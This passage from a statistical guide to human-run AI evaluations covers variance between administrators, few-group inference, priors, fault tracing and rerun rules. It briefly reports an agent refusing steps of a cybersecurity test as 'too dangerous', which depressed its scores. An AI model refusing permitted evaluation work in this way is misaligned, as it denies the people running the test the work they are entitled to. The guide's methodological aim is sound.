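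Hung's study comes closer to measuring a difference between administrators, because it varied how the questions were asked. It used five types of prompt to measure eight language models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory. Three models gave too few usable answers, which left five for the main analysis. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the combination of model, outcome and type of prompt, and 12.4% was common to all types of prompt. Simulated data without any effect of that combination gave a share of up to 36.5% in 95% of cases, so chance could account for part of the 87.6% but not most of it.

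With five types of prompt, the coefficient for a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348. The error variance was therefore about 1.87 times the real variance. A coefficient of 0.80 requires a ratio of 0.25, so the number of prompt types would have to be

$$5\times\frac{1.87}{0.25}\approx 38 .$$

Preferences may be unusually sensitive to how the question is asked, and administrators who share a script would differ much less than these prompts did. But the calculation shows how quickly the required number grows when an interaction is large.

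In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two trained people and seven language models scored 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall than the models' scores, and combining the two improved reliability. Two raters are too few to show how much trained people differ in general, and both scored finished essays rather than running a test.

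The simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* shows why a team should not estimate its components from repeats alone. Repeated scores from the same model and prompt agreed closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, but the coefficient for a single score was only 0.74 once differences between models and prompts counted as error. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four scores from two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Averaging did not remove a bias toward longer answers that all the models shared. Similarly, if three administrators all helped A a little more than B, the interaction would be small but the measured gap between A and B would be biased.

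The studies of hand-run tests do not provide estimates of the administrator and machine components either. The three users in the study of bone stress injuries by Gandini and colleagues each had their own device, and the operators in *RoboColosseum* did not repeat one another's comparisons. A team therefore has to estimate these components from its own sessions. The values of 9, 4, 4 and 2 used here are placeholders.

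## Drawing conclusions from two to five administrators

A team that estimates the administrator components from its own sessions has very little evidence, because each administrator is only one example. Running more sessions hardly helps. If three administrators each ran 10,000 sessions, the team would know almost exactly how those three differ from one another, but it would still have only three people from whom to judge how much administrators differ in general.

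*Inference of Random Effects for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2021) describes this limit in terms of Fisher information, which measures how much information data contain about an unknown quantity. If the number of groups stays the same, adding observations does not keep increasing the information about the variance between groups, so the estimate of that variance never settles on the true value.

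### How little three people reveal

Suppose the effects of administrators follow a normal distribution and the team can observe them without any other error. If the effects of *k* administrators have a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation σ is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}} ,$$

where the two χ² values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three people they are 7.38 and 0.051, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate.

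| Administrators | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |

If the effects of three administrators have a standard deviation of 3 points, the true standard deviation could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 19. At 1.6, the team could almost ignore who ran a session, but at 19, the choice of administrator would matter more than most differences between systems. Real intervals are usually even wider, because random variation between sessions makes each person's effect harder to estimate.

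The simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* show the same pattern. They contain 7,200 ratings but only three rating models. The estimated variance between the models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the variation between repeated runs, of which there were thousands, was only 0.104 to 0.112.

Researchers disagree about how many groups are enough. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, list rules of thumb of five to eight groups in ecology, 10–20 in psychology and 30–50 in sociology. They know of no systematic analysis behind these numbers. A team of three administrators has fewer groups than any of these rules requires.

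### When the estimate is zero

With so few people, statistical software often estimates that administrators do not differ at all. In the example with the assumed variance components, the interaction between system and administrator has a standard deviation of 2 points, but a team with three administrators would still estimate its variance as zero or less about 32% of the time. The figure is about 18% with five administrators and about 6% with ten.

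The same problem affects meta-analysis, which combines results from separate studies much as a team combines results from separate people. According to *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025), classical methods often fail to detect differences between studies when there are only two to four, and so understate the uncertainty of the overall result. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* warns that with fewer than five groups the variance estimate may fall to zero, which reduces the analysis to one that ignores the groups.

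*Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005) shows how misleading an estimate of zero can be, using data from coaching programmes for a school test in eight schools. The best single estimate of the standard deviation between schools is zero, but the data are also compatible with 10 or 20 points. Anyone who takes the zero literally will report effects that look much more precise than they are.

A significance test does not settle whether administrators affect the results. A variance cannot be less than zero, and Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the usual reference distribution for a likelihood-ratio test is wrong at that boundary. Using it anyway roughly doubles the p-value, which makes a real effect even easier to miss. A team that estimates the variance as zero should also report the upper limit of the interval.

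### Three gaps between A and B

Suppose the team has finished the full crossed plan, and A leads B by 7 points in administrator 1's sessions, by 2 in administrator 2's and by 6 in administrator 3's. The mean lead is 5 points. The standard deviation of the three leads is 2.65, so the standard error of the mean is 2.65/√3, or 1.53.

With many administrators, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With three, the standard deviation itself is so uncertain that the multiplier, which comes from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom, rises to 4.30:

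$$5\pm4.30\times1.53 = -1.6 \text{ to } 11.6 .$$

All three administrators found A ahead, but the interval includes zero. Using 1.96 by mistake would give an interval of 2.0 to 8.0, which would look like clear evidence for A.

This interval is for the average gap across all administrators of this kind. The gap that one new administrator would find is even less certain:

$$5\pm4.30\times2.65\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx -8 \text{ to } 18 .$$

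A fourth colleague could therefore find B well ahead without contradicting the first three.

A *sign-flip test* does not assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution. If A and B are equally good and each gap is as likely to favour one system as the other, the gaps of 7, 2 and 6 were equally likely to be −7, 2 and 6, or any other combination of signs. Only two of the eight combinations, all positive and all negative, give a mean at least 5 points from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25.

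No result from three people can do better, even if A leads by 50 points in everyone's sessions. With *k* administrators the smallest possible p-value is

$$\frac{2}{2^k} ,$$

which is 0.125 for four people, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. A team therefore needs at least six administrators to get below 0.05. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.08 for the same three gaps. The lower figure depends on the normal distribution, which nobody can check with three numbers.

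If the team flipped signs for the 40 probes instead of the three administrators, the p-value could be very small. But this would only test whether A's lead would hold with other probes and the same three administrators.

### Fixed or random administrators

The intervals above treat the administrators as random. If the team treats them as fixed and limits its claim to these three people, the differences between them no longer count as error. With 480 sessions per system and a remainder of 20 points that is pure chance, the standard error of the gap is

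$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{480}+\frac{20^2}{480}}\approx1.3 ,$$

and the 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 7.5. The same data thus show a clear lead for these three people and an uncertain one for administrators in general. (Both intervals apply only to these 40 probes and four machines, because all three people used the same ones.)

Gelman lists five definitions of fixed and random effects, finds them incompatible, and prefers to ask whether a conclusion concerns the existing groups or new ones. With a lot of data on only two groups, an analyst knows much about those two but can say little about others. On this view, the estimates for the three administrators are the same whether the analyst uses them to draw conclusions about those three or about new administrators.

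One argument for the fixed approach is that the random one depends on a variance that a small team can hardly estimate. *Fixed-effects model* (2020) makes this argument for meta-analyses with few studies. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, adds that fixed effects need no assumption about how the groups are distributed and discourage people from generalising to groups they have not observed. The caution about generalising is particularly relevant to AI teams, because three colleagues who share an office and learned the script together are not a random sample. Even the wide interval therefore covers only people much like them.

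The main argument for the random approach is that readers usually want a result that holds for other teams. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) warns that ignoring real differences between people gives p-values that are too low for conclusions about people in general. It also says the random approach has little disadvantage when everyone has the same true effect. That may be true in a study with many participants, but with three administrators the random approach widens the margin from 2.5 points to 6.6.

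Simulations in ecology help show when the choice matters. Gomes generated 10,000 datasets for each of nine combinations of sample size and number of sites, with 3, 5 or 10 sites. Each site shifted all of its measurements up or down by the same amount. Both approaches estimated the effects of the other variables about equally accurately, even with three sites, although the estimated variance between sites was too low. This is reassuring about an administrator who raises the scores of both systems equally, but not about one who helps only A, because the simulation kept the effects of the other variables the same at every site.

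Oberpriller and colleagues simulated plants on two to eight mountains, with temperature affecting growth differently on each, and counted how often an analysis found an average effect that did not exist. This should happen 5% of the time. When the analysis ignored which mountain each plant grew on, it happened about 20% of the time if the mountains differed slightly and about 80% if they differed more. A team comparing AI systems would make the equivalent mistake by pooling all sessions without accounting for who ran them.

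They recommend starting with a random-effects model even when there are few groups, and switching to a fixed-effects model if the software estimates a variance of zero. When that happened and they kept the random-effects model, the false-positive rate was about 10%. Their fixed-effects model still estimated a separate temperature effect for each mountain before averaging, so switching to it is not the same as leaving the mountains out of the model.

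Reporting both intervals is the best solution for the evaluation of A and B. The team can say that A scored higher than B with its three administrators, but not yet that A would score higher with another team's administrators.

### What many sessions per person are worth

The number of sessions in a report can make its results look more precise than they are. Gelman describes an experiment with four industrial treatments, each tested on its own five machines with six measurements per machine, for a total of 30 measurements per treatment. A naive analysis and the correct one give the same average for each treatment, but the naive analysis bases its standard error on all 30 measurements. The correct analysis bases it on the five machines, because measurements from the same machine resemble one another.

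Survey researchers express this loss of precision as a *design effect*. If each interviewer conducts *m* interviews, and two answers collected by the same interviewer have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than with independent answers by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

In the full plan, each of the three administrators runs 160 sessions with system A, 480 in all. With a correlation of 0.02, the factor is

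$$1+159\times0.02=4.18 ,$$

so the 480 sessions are worth about as much as 115 independent ones. A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, but it is close to what the assumed components imply. Administrators and their interaction with systems contribute 13 of the 719 units of variance in the scores of one system, which is 0.018.

Adding sessions brings little improvement because, as *m* grows, the effective number of sessions approaches the number of administrators divided by ρ, which is 3/0.02 = 150. If 12 people ran 40 sessions each instead, the effective number for the same 480 sessions would be about 270.

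The formula treats sessions as independent apart from the shared administrator. Here the sessions also reuse the same 40 probes, so A's average is even less precise than the formula implies.

All of this applies to the average score of one system, for instance when the team wants to know whether A reaches 70 points. When the team compares A with B and the same person runs both, much of the loss disappears because the administrator's general effect, which accounts for 9 of the 13 units of variance, cancels. The 4 units from the interaction remain. The correlation between two A-minus-B differences from the same administrator is only about 0.008, and 480 pairs of sessions give about as much information as 210 independent pairs.

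If each system has its own administrator, nothing cancels, and the design effect applies in full to both averages.

### Priors from earlier studies

A Bayesian analysis can make up for some of the missing information with a prior for the size of the differences between administrators. This prior can determine the result when there are only three administrators, though it would hardly matter with hundreds.

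*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) demonstrates this with the school data. A uniform prior, which treats every standard deviation as equally plausible, worked well for all eight schools but gave too much weight to unreasonably large differences when the analysis included only the first three. With two groups it fails completely, because the estimated standard deviation is in effect infinite.

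Gelman replaced it with a *half-Cauchy* prior, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly, so large values remain possible if the data support them. He set its scale to 25 points on a test where a standard deviation above 100 would be unrealistic. This removed most of the implausible values without noticeably changing the rest. Another popular choice, the inverse-gamma prior, can be strongly concentrated near zero. Gelman advises against it because data can never rule out a variance of zero, so they can't keep the prior from pulling the estimate down.

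A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), instead favours a half-normal prior, which falls off faster and so gives large values less probability.

The gaps of 7, 2 and 6 show how much this decision matters. In this example, the prior describes the standard deviation of the true A-minus-B gap between administrators. The example also assumes a random error of 2.2 points in each gap, which is what 160 sessions per system would produce.

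| Half-normal prior | What it assumes | 95% interval for the mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of 3 points | The standard deviation is almost certainly below 6 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Scale of 10 points | The standard deviation is almost certainly below 20 | −1.8 to 11.8 |

A is ahead under the first prior, but the result is inconclusive under the second. We cannot tell from the data which prior is better, because random error alone would give the three gaps a standard deviation of 2.2, close to the observed 2.65.

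A team that takes its prior from earlier studies assumes that the administrators in those studies resemble its own. No AI study has published a suitable estimate, so the team would have to borrow one from psychological testing or from language models that act as judges, and neither is a close match. The team's own earlier evaluations with the same kind of script would be a better source. Either way, the team should choose the prior before it sees the gaps between administrators, and repeat the analysis with a wider prior.

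Research on raters suggests that the prior is unlikely to help much. In *Comparing Hyperprior Distributions to Estimate Variance Components for Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2020) simulated two, three or five raters who each scored 30 subjects. A half-t prior, from the same family as the half-Cauchy, worked better than a uniform one, but having slightly more raters made more difference than the choice of prior.

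### Corrections for small samples

A team can also stay with conventional statistics and correct for the small number of administrators. The multiplier of 4.30 in the interval from −1.6 to 11.6 is the simplest such correction. Statistical software includes more general versions, such as the Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger methods, which estimate the degrees of freedom when the plan is unbalanced.

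These corrections need no outside information, but they assume that the administrators' gaps are roughly normal and independent. Administrators who share tips with each other are not independent. Oberpriller and colleagues also note that the p-values are exact only for simple, balanced plans.

An interaction estimate of zero can undo the correction, because the software may then base its degrees of freedom on the hundreds of sessions, as if administrators made no difference. The safest method for a balanced plan is therefore to calculate one A-minus-B gap per administrator and apply an ordinary t-interval to those two to five numbers. This method does not estimate the interaction separately, so it avoids the problem of a zero estimate.

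Intervals for agreement coefficients need similar care. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) compares methods for data in which each rater scored only some of the subjects. It favors maximum likelihood, with intervals from random simulation, over a Bayesian analysis, so a Bayesian approach is not automatically better for small teams.

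### Leaving out one administrator at a time

A simpler check is to repeat the comparison, leaving out one administrator at a time. A's mean lead is 4 points without administrator 1, 6.5 without administrator 2, and 4.5 without administrator 3. A leads in all three cases, so no single administrator is responsible for its lead.

If the three gaps were instead 15, 0 and 0, the mean would still be 5, but it would drop to zero without administrator 1. The team should then read administrator 1's transcripts before reporting any lead.

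This check assumes very little, but it doesn't show how the result would change with new administrators. If all three administrators share a habit that favours A, A will still lead whichever one is left out. A method called the jackknife turns the three leave-one-out averages into a standard error, which for a simple mean is the same 1.53 points as before.

### Adding people instead of sessions

The most effective remedy is to divide the work among more people. With the assumed components, the typical margin of the 95% interval for the mean gap would be:

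| Plan | Sessions | Margin of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three administrators, 320 sessions each | 960 | ±9.0 |
| Three administrators, 640 sessions each | 1,920 | ±8.0 |
| Six administrators, 160 sessions each | 960 | ±4.5 |

Doubling the sessions takes another 240 hours and barely narrows the interval, while dividing the same number of sessions among six people halves it. Most of this gain comes from the multiplier falling from 4.30 to 2.57, and some comes from averaging the interaction over more people. The earlier comparison of plans, in which doubling the probes looked better than doubling the administrators, left out the multiplier's effect because it treated the components as known.

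In the plan with six people, each person runs every probe with both systems on two of the four machines, and uses all four machines equally often overall. Such incomplete plans also work well for raters. In *Interrater reliability for multilevel data*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022) found that small numbers of raters were the main source of bias in their estimates, and that most of the difficulties diminished when they assigned each rater only part of the material. In an example from the 2025 article by ten Hove and colleagues, six research assistants each rate 20 of 60 videos, so every video gets two ratings.

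At two and a half hours of practice per person, training three extra administrators takes seven and a half hours, which is little compared with 240 hours of sessions. The benefit of adding them depends on the newcomers following the script as well as the others and coming from the group to which the conclusion should apply. If the conclusion is about experienced testers, three interns would add irrelevant variation. Three people trained by administrator 1 might repeat that administrator's habits.

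## Tracing a discrepancy to its cause

With so few administrators, one unusual set of results can decide the comparison between A and B, so the team should look for the cause before reporting an average. The team can correct some causes, such as a wrong setting, but others, such as differences in skill between administrators, are part of the uncertainty and should stay in the results.

### Seven checks in order

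Suppose administrators 1 and 2 gave the same 40 probes to system B, each on their own machine, and got different pass rates. The team can work through these checks until it finds the cause:

| Check | What the team does | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Versions and settings | Compares the two administrators' logs | Under an hour |
| 2. Transcripts | Reads both transcripts for each probe with different results | 1–3 hours |
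| 3. Blind rescoring | Has a third person score all 80 transcripts without knowing who ran them | 4 hours |
| 4. Repeat | Has both administrators run the probes again on their own machines | 20 hours |
| 5. Swap only the person | Has administrator 1 run the probes on machine 2 | 10 hours |
| 6. Swap only the machine | Has administrator 2 run the probes on machine 1 | 10 hours |
| 7. Reference system | Lets software run a fixed model on both machines | Overnight |

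The quick checks come first partly because they use the sessions that showed the discrepancy. New sessions take place later, when a provider may have changed the system, and they can repeat the original mistake. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tests a method in which a language model picks the best of eight answers. The scoring program scored the most common answer instead of the model's pick, which made the method look 8 to 17 points more accurate than it was. Rerunning the test would have given the same wrong result. The researchers found the bug because two figures that should have differed matched to the decimal place.

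Drug laboratories follow a similar order. Under FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), supervisors should discuss the method with the analyst and check the raw data, calculations and instruments before any retest and, where possible, before anyone discards the prepared samples. In an AI evaluation, the stored transcripts serve the same purpose as those samples.

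The first check should cover the test software as well as the model. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, from the Inspect Evals collection of ready-made AI tests, warns that a software upgrade can change results through bug fixes or new time limits.

Reading transcripts can reveal causes that can't be found by comparing settings. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, investigated unexpectedly low scores on a cybersecurity test and found that the agent had refused some steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search missed some refusals because models phrase them in many ways. The team should also read some pairs of transcripts with matching results. If replies break off as often in those pairs as in pairs with different results, the incomplete replies do not explain the discrepancy.

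Check 4 measures repeatability. The team should repeat all the probes or a random selection. If it repeats only the probes that B failed, some will pass by luck and the problem will seem to have disappeared.

Check 5 changes only the person compared with administrator 2's sessions on machine 2, and check 6 changes only the machine. The team should mix the sessions for checks 4 to 6 over the same days, as in the main evaluation. A fully crossed plan already contains all four combinations of administrator and machine, so the team only has to look up the results.

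### What the pattern suggests

| Pattern | Likely causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The gap follows the person | Different follow-ups, retries or patience | Branches and retries in the logs |
| The gap follows the machine | App version, limits on memory or reply length, connection, location | The exact requests and the number of errors on each machine |
| The gap appears for one system only | An update, an account setting, or an administrator who knows that system well | That system's settings, and whether administrators could identify it |
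| The gap vanishes on blind rescoring | Strict or lenient marking, or expectations | The scoring guide, followed by rescoring of all transcripts |
| The gap grows with time | Practice, fatigue, drift from the script, or changes to a system | Scores by date for each administrator, each system and the reference system |

A discrepancy may have several small causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. Staff switched to the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 optional software features and tested each type of hardware. They found no single large fault, but some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

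### A worked case

Suppose the team chose the plan in which each administrator runs both systems on a machine of their own. The 240 sessions took 60 hours and gave these results:

| | Probes A passed, out of 40 | Probes B passed, out of 40 | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator 1, machine 1 | 30 | 28 | 5 points |
| Administrator 2, machine 2 | 29 | 16 | 32.5 points |
| Administrator 3, machine 3 | 32 | 26 | 15 points |

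System B's pass rate is 30 points lower with administrator 2 than with administrator 1. B passed 14 probes only with administrator 1 and two only with administrator 2. If each of these 16 probes were equally likely to favor either administrator, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.42% of the time. But the team picked out the largest of six gaps (three pairs of administrators for each of two systems), which raises the probability to as much as 2.5%, still low enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

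According to the logs, both machines ran the same version of B and the same script, with reasoning effort set to "default". B's answers on machine 2 are shorter and contain more slips, but the transcripts show no errors or departures from the script. Administrator 3 rescores the 80 transcripts blind and changes four verdicts, but the totals stay at 28 and 16.

The team then plans new sessions with B. It will start with ten randomly chosen probes in each combination of person and machine, and continue to all 40 if the 95% margin of error for either effect exceeds 20 points. The stopping rule depends on precision, so nobody can stop the test just because they like the result.

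| B's passes | First 10 probes | All 40 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator 1, machine 1 | 7 | 26 |
| Administrator 1, machine 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Administrator 2, machine 1 | 6 | 27 |
| Administrator 2, machine 2 | 4 | 15 |

After the first ten probes, machine 1 leads machine 2 by 20 points (95% interval about −10 to 50), and administrator 1 leads administrator 2 by 10 points (−21 to 41). Both intervals include 0 and 30, so the swap is too small to identify the cause. Either the machine or the administrator could explain all of the original 30-point gap or none of it.

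To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two sets of sessions with the same probes, the team needs about

$$n=\frac{d\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

probes, where *d* is the share of probes with different results. In the original sessions, *d* was 16/40, or 0.4. A 30-point difference therefore requires about 35 probes, and a 10-point difference more than 300.

With all 40 probes, B passes 53 of 80 sessions on machine 1 and 33 of 80 on machine 2, a difference of 25 percentage points with an interval from about 10 to 40. The administrators differ by 2.5 points, with an interval from −13 to 18. The pass rate varies with the machine, although the administrators may also differ somewhat.

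The reference system passes 169 of 240 sessions on machine 1 and 166 of 240 on machine 2. The 90% interval for the difference, about −5 to 7 points, is within the team's 10-point margin. A also did about equally well on both machines, so the cause is probably something on machine 2 that only B uses. The team finds an older version of B's app there, with a lower default reasoning effort. They had missed the difference because the logs recorded the effort only as "default".

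Companies sometimes change their products' default settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company lowered its coding tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after users complained.

The team updates B's app, and administrator 2 repeats all 80 sessions on machine 2, since repeating only B's would put the two systems' sessions in different weeks. A now passes 28 probes and B passes 27, which supports the diagnosis. A's leads with the three administrators are now 5, 2.5 and 15 points, so its mean lead falls from 17.5 to 7.5 points. The 95% interval based on three administrators runs from −9 to 24 points. The team reports that A led with these administrators but might not lead with others.

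The new sessions took 60 hours, the same as the original evaluation. If the log had recorded the app's version, the first check could have revealed the cause in less than an hour.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A team cannot swap the servers inside a provider's data centre, so it may be unable to trace a fault there. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains three such faults, which made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use Claude directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

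| Fault | What happened | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but at most 0.18% on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's |
| Corrupted output | From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes produced unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | TPU servers for Anthropic's own API |
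| Lost tokens | In late August, new code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable token | TPU servers for Anthropic's own API. Confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected for two other models |

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose, hypothetically, that a session on the wrong server has a 50% chance of passing instead of 70%. If 0.8% of sessions go there, the same as the initial share of misrouted requests, the average pass rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. Even at 16%, it falls by 3.2 points, while the standard error over 40 sessions is about 7 points.

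Users' complaints eventually led to the discovery. The complaints began in early August but looked like normal variation until they became more frequent and persistent late in the month. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change to request routing that day, which had sent more requests to the wrong servers.

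The compiler bug sometimes disappeared when engineers switched on debugging tools. They eventually isolated it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors, a comparison in which only the machine changed. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

The first fault could easily look like a difference between administrators. Once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, so one administrator's whole conversation could be affected while a colleague's was not. Repeating sessions at different times makes such a fault easier to recognise. If the log records exact times, the team can also compare its results with a provider's later report.

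### When a system changes between runs

Repeats and swaps can explain an earlier result only if the system has not changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide how much to invest in startups with different founders. One model, accessed under the same dated name, received byte-identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. It favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the effect shrank to about four fifths of its original size. Facchini could not establish what had changed in the system behind that name.

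The log should therefore include the model name that the provider returns with each answer, if it returns one. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports that on 19 September 2026, requests for one DeepSeek model began going to a newer model without notice. The returned name revealed the switch, and the researchers excluded the affected rerun from their analysis.

An unchanged model name is weaker evidence that the setup stayed the same. In *Silent Updates* (2026), all nine providers surveyed offered versioned names, but only five documented a way to fix a particular version. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found 37 different configuration codes in 11,600 replies from one fixed version of GPT-4o. This shows that a dated name does not guarantee a constant setup, although a new code does not prove that the answers changed.

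Sending the same short set of prompts at regular intervals can help detect changes to a model or its settings. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), software tested a model every hour and detected most of the deliberate changes at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Replaying a log does not recreate the original conversation. If the team sends the administrator's old messages again, B may answer differently, and the administrator's next message may no longer fit B's answer. If the team also inserts B's old answers, it tests only what B would write next.

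The visible text may also omit something that affected the answer. For about two weeks in spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. An administrator who took a break of more than an hour could have found the system more forgetful than a colleague who worked straight through did. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problem at first.

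### Rules for reruns and exclusions

Correcting only unwelcome results biases the outcome, even if every correction is justified. Suppose B's true pass rate is 70%. Whenever B scores below 70% on 40 probes, the team repeats the run and uses the second result, even if it is lower. On average, the team will report about 73%, because only low scores are replaced. The FDA calls repeating a test until it passes and ignoring the failures "testing into compliance".

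These rules reduce the bias:

1. Before the evaluation, the team decides how large a gap triggers an investigation and how many reruns it allows. The same limits apply to both systems, whichever one is ahead.
2. Someone who does not know the system or the score decides whether a session is void.
3. A session is void only if the team can identify a fault in how it ran.
4. After finding a fault, the team looks for it in all sessions with both systems. It repeats every affected session, including those that passed.
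5. The team repeats A and B together, with the same probes, administrator and machine.
6. A new result replaces the old one only if the team found a fault. Otherwise, both count. The team keeps and reports the old results in either case.

Excluding failed sessions can be as misleading as repeating them selectively. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, a limit on prompt length caused 151 requests to fail, mostly on difficult questions with long solutions. One method scored 67.9% on the remaining 78 questions, and 47.3% on all 150 after the researchers fixed the limit and ran the missing questions.

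Restarting interrupted sessions can also introduce bias. In *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, Grabowski quotes a warning from DeepSeek's researchers that restarting interrupted answers favours short ones. Suppose half of B's conversations would last 5 minutes and half 30, and the connection has a 1% chance of failing each minute. If the administrator restarts until a session finishes, only about 44% of completed sessions will be long. Resuming an interrupted session avoids this, if the system allows it. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a guide to its evaluation software, recommends checking whether the results of repeated items differ noticeably from the rest.

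Sometimes the team can recover a result instead of excluding it. When 251 of 248,400 answers did not follow the required format, Facchini extracted the decision from each with one fixed rule. Leaving them out would have biased one model's results, because the formatting errors were more common for some kinds of founder.

### What the report should state

Readers cannot judge a result without knowing how the team obtained it. For the worked case, the report should include at least the following:

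| Information | In the worked case |
|---|---|
| Who ran what on which machine | Three administrators each ran A and B on their own machine, so the main plan cannot separate people from machines |
| Versions, settings and dates | Both systems, their apps, the script and the scoring guide, with the date of every change |
| Session counts | 120 per system in the final result, and 160 more with B to find the cause |
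| Exclusions and reruns | 40 sessions with each system replaced because of the outdated app on machine 2 |
| Agreement | Blind rescoring of 80 transcripts left 95% of the verdicts unchanged |
| Interactions | A's lead was 5, 2.5 and 15 points with the three administrators. Before the update, machine 2 lowered B's score but not noticeably A's |
| Result before and after corrections | A's mean lead was 17.5 points before and 7.5 after, with a final 95% interval from −9 to 24 |
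| Remaining doubts | Administrators 1 and 2 could still differ by up to 18 points in the results they get from B |

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also recommends publishing transcripts and showing how much the results for each task vary between runs. Outsiders can use the transcripts to rescore the sessions and look for faults the team missed.
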